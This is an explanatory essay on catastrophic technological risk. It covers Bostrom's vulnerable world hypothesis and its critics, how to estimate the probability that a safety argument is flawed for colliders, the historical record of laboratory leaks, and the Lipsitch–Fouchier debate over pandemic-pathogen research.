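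He does not say how strong this bias should be. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes it as non-absolute, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far practice should honour it. Philosophers also disagree about where the reason to preserve things comes from:

- Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value.
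- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks the reason comes from people's attachments, which are painful to break.
- *Warrants to conserve* (2021) traces it to particular features of the things themselves, without relying on status quo bias.

Bushnell (2022) raises a difficulty for conservatism about institutions. People value the same institution differently, so a general preference for the status quo may favour some people over others.

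Cohen's view matters most for gambles that put everything at risk. A 60 per cent chance of tripling all the value in the world, with a 40 per cent chance of destroying it, would on average leave 1.8 times as much value as before, so someone who simply maximises expected value would accept. A conservative like Cohen has a reason to refuse, because the people and places at stake are not interchangeable with better ones. The same person also has a reason to support vaccines and asteroid defence, since doing nothing will not preserve what exists.

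Another conservative argument concerns arrangements whose purpose nobody remembers. In G. K. Chesterton's example, a reformer wants to remove a fence across a road because he can't see what it is for. Chesterton advises him to find out first. In 1958, China began a campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain. But sparrows also ate insects, and with fewer sparrows, insects did more damage to the crops.

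Long survival does not prove that an arrangement is good, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolved traits, which may suit an environment that no longer exists or help us reproduce without making us happier. But Chesterton's advice is useful in laboratories, where some of the most important safeguards may be accidental. Making a virus from scratch used to be slow and difficult. Nobody intended this as a safeguard, but it kept most people from trying. A company that sells an easier method removes this protection, perhaps without noticing it.

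### Who gains and who loses

"Progress" can mean that people know more and can do more, or that their lives get better. The two often go together, but not always. In the 1920s, oil companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Drivers got better engines and the companies made money, while children breathed in lead, which damages the brain. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

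Bostrom and Ord warn against rejecting a benefit just because it reaches some people first. They ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had access to education. That is a good answer to complaints about unequal gains, but not to complaints from people who bear a risk and get nothing in return.

Catastrophic accidents are an extreme case. Suppose thirty researchers want to run an experiment with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Each researcher faces about the same risk of death as on a 250-mile drive, which most people would accept for a chance at a major discovery. But the expected number of deaths is 8,000. The researchers could be careful about their own safety and still impose an unacceptable risk on everyone else.

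Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that research would have produced sooner. A presumption against all change would fail to account for these harms. For ordinary accidents, governments can let the work go ahead and make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but this wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or to compensate.

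## Could a discovery destroy civilisation by default?

The need for a general rule against ruinous gambles depends partly on whether ruinous technologies exist. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, so if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it. Bostrom attributes the good record so far to luck rather than careful policy.

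### Easy nukes

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Confiscating the materials would have been hopeless, since glass and metal are everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass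 or electricity, and the police may execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so energy is not what makes real nuclear weapons expensive. The world was protected by a fact about uranium and plutonium that nobody chose or could have known beforehand.

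### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
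2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today, and is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by 15 per cent at most.

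This is far short of an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom sets the threshold there to identify what would be bad enough to outweigh ordinary objections to surveillance and world government. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe. Someone could reasonably believe the first version and doubt the second.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

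### Four kinds of vulnerability

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that members of the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. The more harm one incident does, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
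- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles on submarines and retaliate after a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear could have pushed either of them into war.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** Huge numbers of people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that burning fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20°C. He suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's people into a ruinous habit.
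- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who discover it devastate civilisation by accident.

### Disaster without malice

The strangelets in the last example are particles of strange matter, a hypothetical substance. In Bostrom's scenario, a physics experiment creates strangelets, which convert ordinary matter into more strange matter until nothing is left of the Earth. Physicists have analysed this risk and found it negligible. Bostrom thinks that if it did happen, the most likely explanation would be a hidden flaw in their analysis rather than extraordinarily bad luck.

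Such flaws do occur. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested under the name Castle Bravo, left one reaction out of their calculations, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the expected six. The earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was right. If an explosion could have ignited it, and physicists had missed this as the bomb's designers missed the reaction in 1954, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have ended human history.

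Bostrom counts a catastrophe as inadvertent, or Type-0, only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Suppose the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed another ten years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the resulting disaster, but Bostrom would classify it as Type-2a, because rivalry pushed people into taking the risk.

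Policing people's intentions therefore does not prevent Type-0 disasters. An officer watching the physicists would see competent people doing approved work, and a world government might well have funded the experiment. Bostrom defines the other three types with reference to the semi-anarchic default condition, but not Type-0. Even a civilisation with perfect policing and perfect cooperation, the remedies that follow from the hypothesis, could destroy itself by mistake.

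Learning more before the experiment, and waiting for the answer, could help. Bostrom calls extra caution "a weak and limited strategy" in general, but he accepts that it could work against Type-0 if the first group to reach the technology is careful and less careful groups don't rush in behind it. In a note to his example of a ten-year delay, he remarks, "And if 10 years, why not permanently". One answer is that physicists would have reached a result in those ten years. The reason for waiting would have gone if they had proved that the atmosphere could not burn, and no sane government would have wanted the test if they had proved that it would.

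The second result would have created a different problem, because anyone who wanted to destroy the world would then have known which experiment to do. Discovering a danger before anyone does the experiment can turn a Type-0 vulnerability into a Type-1 if the experiment is easy enough.

### Bostrom's four responses

The first possible response is to restrict technological development. Bostrom thinks stopping all of it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up particular lines of work. One example is using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones where possible.

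A second response is to change people's motives. This could help when only a few governments have the dangerous technology, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To see why, suppose the residual is 8,000 people, or one in a million. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology, so suppose the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Reducing the residual to 4,000 helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has about a 6 per cent chance.

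The third response is extremely effective preventive policing. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, called a "freedom tag". Software analyses the recordings as they come in and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system might be used.

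The fourth response is global governance strong enough to stop countries from starting wars, racing to build dangerous weapons or refusing to police their own citizens. Bostrom argues that policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, and that the world may need to build both in advance. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next, leaving no time to set up a surveillance system.

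Bostrom has serious reservations about both surveillance and world government. Surveillance could help despots crush rebellions, and people who know they are being recorded may become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. He therefore offers only a pro tanto reason for them, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not say whether the case for them is stronger overall than the case against.

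### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom mostly treats inventions as random draws from an urn, which they aren't, and then looks for ways to control the results. Ćirković would prefer to map the possible technologies, find the black balls (those that would destroy civilisation by default) and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help in the same way that knowing how a car's thousands of parts fit together helps a mechanic find a fault. Engineers already study devices that nobody can build yet by asking what known physics allows.

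Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests imagining that the balls' texture gives a clue to their colour, and that elastic bands join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. A map would also show malicious people where to look, and it would be least reliable for Type-0 vulnerabilities, where the danger comes from something nobody has understood.

Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants may never have seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a curious chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants wouldn't recognise this danger until they understood combustion. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the chemistry is plausible enough for an illustration.

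A related objection is that a ball's colour depends on which other balls people have drawn. Nielsen gives the example of a pathogen, which may cause a pandemic in one population but not in another that is already immune. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay for a contest in criticism of effective altruism, uses this point to argue for progress. It argues that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because they will then sometimes draw a danger and its antidote together.

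Drawing several balls at once helps only slightly in this simple model. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one at a time, the chance that the antidote comes before the black ball is 50 per cent. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes before the black ball or in the same handful is about 55 per cent. This assumes that discovering an antidote is as good as using it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and a virus has to escape only once. In a Type-0 accident, an antidote would help only if it were already in place before the first experiment.

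The essay also argues that beneficial inventions so greatly outnumber black balls that each black ball almost certainly has an antidote. But having many beneficial inventions doesn't guarantee that one will counter a particular danger, since even a million useful drugs, for example, would not stop a strangelet.

### A remedy that could become a catastrophe

Governments have caused most of the worst man-made disasters on record. *Enlightenment Values* points out that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, which is close to Bostrom's threshold. A world state with total surveillance would need to keep its power for centuries, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself.

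Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance becomes more totalitarian, it could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would then seem to justify more surveillance.

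Bostrom's best reply is that refusing to prepare also risks tyranny. A government that builds a surveillance system in a panic, after losing several cities, will probably build a worse one than people who planned it calmly. He suggests that the system could stay on standby, with control divided among independent groups who must all agree before anyone can use it. Nielsen wonders whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting privacy and liberty at least as well as today's institutions do. Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

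The low threshold for devastation weakens the case for risking tyranny to prevent it. Suppose that universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but add a 2 per cent chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny. If devastation means human extinction, many people would accept the surveillance. But if it means losing 15 per cent of humanity and then rebuilding, the tyranny could be worse, because people might never escape it.

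Limits aimed at accidents should need much less surveillance. Only a few large laboratories can build a particle collider, so inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. This advantage disappears if the dangerous equipment becomes cheap, as is happening in parts of biology.

### Could anyone show that the hypothesis is false?

A record of safe inventions can't disprove the hypothesis, because the next invention might destroy civilisation by default. *Enlightenment Values* calls the hypothesis statistically undecidable until somebody makes such an invention or there is nothing left to invent. Nielsen agrees that it can't be tested in the usual way. Even if a cheap invention wiped out civilisation, that would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

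The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is just as hard to test. On this view, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts treat this as obvious. But it was not obvious beforehand that nuclear weapons would work, either. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives".

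Past surprises like this can make the vulnerable world hypothesis more plausible, but they don't prove it or show how probable it is. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Claims about particular experiments are easier to judge because they don't require a view about every possible invention.

### Recipes for ruin

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Such a recipe resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, but people could cause the harm without intending it. One example is a small group that creates a devastating pathogen "deliberately or accidentally".

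Nielsen thinks people will probably discover such recipes one day if research continues under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would bring them sooner. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it would give people and the barriers it would lower, whether or not it got out of control.

He admits that his belief in recipes for ruin rests largely on intuition. He also stresses that what counts as a recipe for ruin depends on existing defences. A missile that would destroy a country today might be nearly harmless if the country had already built an effective shield.

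Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies people had. An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he finds it implausible. He takes self-replicating nanobots more seriously, because something similar has happened twice before, when life began and when the early atmosphere filled with oxygen. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it.

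Only a dominant recipe supports a permanent limit, because no defence against it is coming and waiting doesn't make the work any safer. If a dangerous virus is easy to make but a vaccine could stop it, there is a reason to hold back the work only until enough people have been vaccinated. That limit is conditional, even if the condition takes fifty years to meet.

Deutsch would object that nobody can predict which defences people will invent, and this is a strong reason not to call any particular virus undefendable. But his own principle covers only what the laws of physics allow, and they may not allow a defence against everything. Even a planet-destroying experiment might not justify a permanent limit, since people who had settled other planets could try it far from anyone's home. Ćirković suggests using space in this way. An experiment that triggered vacuum decay would be a stronger candidate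 for a permanent limit, because this hypothetical change in the structure of space would spread at close to the speed of light and leave nowhere to hide.

Identifying a dominant recipe may also require some of the research that leads to it. The chemists on Nielsen's magnesium planet would have to learn how metals burn before they could know that nobody should ever make a spark.

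## How often does research go wrong by accident?

Research can accidentally cause a disaster when scientists misjudge what an experiment will do, which is how Bostrom's Type-0 catastrophes begin, or when they know the danger but fail to contain it. The best-documented misjudgments come from physics, and most known containment failures come from biology.

### Two calculations about bombs

When physicists at Los Alamos checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they worried mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy if they get hot enough to fuse, but the reaction would spread only if the burning air produced heat faster than it lost it. Based on their calculations, Emil Konopinski and his colleagues did not expect this to happen. But according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they also noted a "distant probability"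 that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They thought further work was highly desirable, partly because their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later made the decision sound more precise. He reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that he would have called off the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says it is hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Konopinski's argument was about whether a reaction could sustain itself, and an argument of that kind is either right or wrong but doesn't give a probability.

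The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb exploded with roughly two to four times its predicted yield because its designers made the sort of mistake that Konopinski had worried about. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model of the explosion was too narrow. It left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the bomb, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

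The designers were experts in a hard science, and they knew that the stakes were high. Their famous failure shows that expertise and high stakes are not enough to prevent a large error, although one case does not show how often such experts go wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their answer assumes that their own argument is sound. Ord and colleagues give a formula that drops this assumption:

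P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. We also think catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, with a chance of one in a thousand.

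- The sound argument contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or about one in a billion.
- The possible flaw contributes one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. If we put 10<sup>−40</sup> into the example instead of one in a billion, the total is still about one in a million.

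To estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but Ord and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who also have good reason to be careful, make dosing errors about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth are presumably more careful than either group. But their error rate would have to be about a million times lower than one in 1,000 before we could accept their estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk, unless disaster would be very unlikely even if they were wrong.

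Errors can enter at three levels:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model.** The designers of Castle Bravo knew the theory but left out something that mattered.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside, because nobody had discovered it.

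Checking the arithmetic again would have saved the spacecraft, but it would not have helped Kelvin.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. An experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, just as a bridge will usually stand even if an engineer made a mistake when checking it. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this chance is for colliders, so the one in a thousand in their example is only an illustration.

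Critics have also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The formula is therefore useful only when somebody has described how the disaster might happen. They point out that the formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

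### The safety of colliders

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), it asked physicists to review fears that the collider could cause a disaster. They concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" firmly excluded the proposed disasters, and they saw no reason to delay the opening. Like Hut and Rees, they also pointed out that the Moon has survived cosmic rays, evidence that does not depend on theories about strange matter.

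The comparison with the Moon is incomplete because any strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would keep moving very fast and might do no harm. Two beams meeting head-on in a collider could make a slow one, which would have more chance to react with ordinary matter. Arnon Dar and his colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, new stars would absorb them, and dangerous ones would make the stars explode. Dar's team used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to put the risk below two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

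Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found possible flaws in this argument too, although they did not affect the theoretical case that dangerous strangelets don't exist or that RHIC couldn't make them. By Kent's account, the Brookhaven reviewers changed their position considerably in a later version of their report. They acknowledged that if strangelets had particular unfortunate properties, none of the astronomical limits on the risk would hold, and they said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable.

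Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. They also say that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety case, until Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back. Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 calculation put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right about what survivors can infer, no correction was needed. Either way, the new limit was lower than the old one, so finding a flaw did not mean the danger was larger than people had thought.

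Physicists learned from this when they studied black holes at the LHC. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments, each of which would still help if the previous ones failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago, without destroying it.
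3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments rely on some of the same physics, so a second argument reduces the risk by less than this, but the reduction could still be large.

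Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the LHC needed more analysis. The world then had 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. With a limit of one expected death, that chance would have to be below 1.5 in a million. Many physicists would accept even that figure because they think the disasters are far-fetched for reasons beyond any one safety report, but they would have to be very confident in those reasons.

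### What escapes from laboratories

Biologists have a real record of failures, although it is a poor one. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Some of the best-studied incidents are very different from one another:

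- In 1955, an American company sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. It left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten.
- In 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax drifted over the neighbourhood. The official toll was 66 deaths.
- In 1995, Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators think it escaped from there.

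The first two accidents happened in manufacturing, not research, so 70 is not a count of experiments gone wrong. Other leaks came from research laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes of the SARS virus, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. The same review cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, which attributed 69.3 per cent of them to procedural errors by staff.

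Experience does not prevent these errors. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly in highly educated people who had worked with germs for years. Six of the nine involved salmonella or *E. coli*, which are much less frightening than a new influenza virus.

All such lists are incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that the case studies behind them rely on people reporting their own accidents. Governments also sometimes hide accidents. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until thirteen years later. The true number of leaks is higher than 70, and the share that involved deaths is probably lower than 41 per cent, because an infection that makes nobody seriously ill may never be noticed.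 We also do not know how much laboratory work was done over those 124 years, so we cannot calculate an accident rate from the count.

The largest uncertainty is COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed. Dhawan and colleagues compare it with known leaks but do not claim that a laboratory caused it. If a laboratory did, that accident killed far more people than all the others on most lists combined.

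### The influenza of 1977

In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. This type of virus had disappeared from humans in 1957, so people under about 20 had no immunity to it. Viruses mutate as they spread, but *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the genes of the 1977 strain were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, so the virus had evidently been frozen for most of the intervening years.

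Researchers disagree about how the virus got out. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, agree that the epidemic was probably not natural. They consider a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, and deliberate release as a weapon, and conclude that there is not enough evidence to determine which happened. Some of the virus samples were sensitive to temperature, which Dhawan and colleagues regard as a sign of work on live vaccines.

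The timing also points to vaccines. A small outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in early 1976 led the United States to start a national vaccination programme, and scientists elsewhere began their own vaccine research. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, think this is the most plausible explanation of how the old virus came back. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines against the swine strain because the vaccine virus might spread.

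Rozo and Gronvall say that the 1977 flu pandemic is less relevant to today's debate about enhancing viruses because there are plausible explanations other than a laboratory accident. That is reasonable if the question is whether a modern high-security laboratory will leak. But if a vaccine trial started the pandemic, research has already caused one by accident, though a mild one.

### Lipsitch and Fouchier

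None of these accidents came close to ending civilisation. The fear is that the same sort of accident could happen with a much worse germ, and in 2014 two public health researchers tried to calculate the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered research that makes influenza viruses both virulent and easy to transmit:

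1. American laboratories working with dangerous germs reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is at least 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.
2. Models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one such infection would spread out of control.
3. Multiplying these gives a chance of between about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.
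4. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of people. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, it would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion.

The expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. At the same rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. The paper originally gave the lower estimate of deaths in a pandemic as 2 million, which was ten times too small, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's erratum (2015) corrected it two months later.

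The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam does this kind of research, published a reply in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that the estimate came from ordinary laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. He started from the absence of any viral infections in the American reports, and then reduced the risk further:

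- by a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs;
- by about 3 for vaccinating staff, and by 5 for giving them antiviral drugs after any exposure;
- by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus;
- by another 100 for quarantine;
- by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, not people.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory per year | at least 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million |
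| Chance that the infection spreads | 5 to 60% | 0.00025 to 0.003% |
| Both together, per laboratory per year | about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million because they differ by a factor of 2,000 on the chance of infection and by a factor of 20,000 on the chance of spread.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. When a limited record contains no viral infections, the true rate could still be higher than one in that number of years, because the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is three times as high. Viral infections had also occurred at high-containment laboratories in other countries. They called the factors of 10 for better containment and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical data, they thought vaccines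 and drugs would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the American reports had already received vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier was partly counting that protection twice.

Their best objection is that one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. Multiplying the benefits of Fouchier's precautions makes sense only if the precautions fail independently. Quarantine and prompt treatment both require somebody to notice the exposure. In three incidents at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that became public in 2014, staff sent out material without realising that it contained something dangerous. A laboratory that doesn't know it has received a live virus has no reason to vaccinate or quarantine anyone. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that in 2005 an influenza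 virus that had not circulated since 1968 went by mistake to laboratories in 18 countries.

Fouchier has a stronger case about the virus itself. A strain that spreads among ferrets may not spread well among people, and nobody knows how many people it would kill. He also points out that mild cases of the natural virus often go unrecorded, so its death rate may be much lower than 60 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already listed some of these as reasons their figures might be too high. But if ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people, we also learn less about human pandemics from the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote Fouchier's earlier description of his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

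The formula from *Probing the Improbable* offers one way to combine the two estimates. Suppose that Fouchier's argument has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and that if it is flawed, the true risk is the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby, one in 10,000 per year. The overall risk is then about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure. To get near one in 33 billion, we would have to be almost certain that every important step in his argument was right. One in a million is still 100 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, so good precautions could make a great difference even if we do not believe Fouchier's figure.

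Fouchier adds that natural influenza pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is probably true even on his critics' figures, which would give ten laboratories between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of starting a pandemic each year. But the laboratory risk adds to the natural one, so whether the research is worth doing depends partly on how much it reduces the danger from natural pandemics.

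## Does faster progress lower the total risk?

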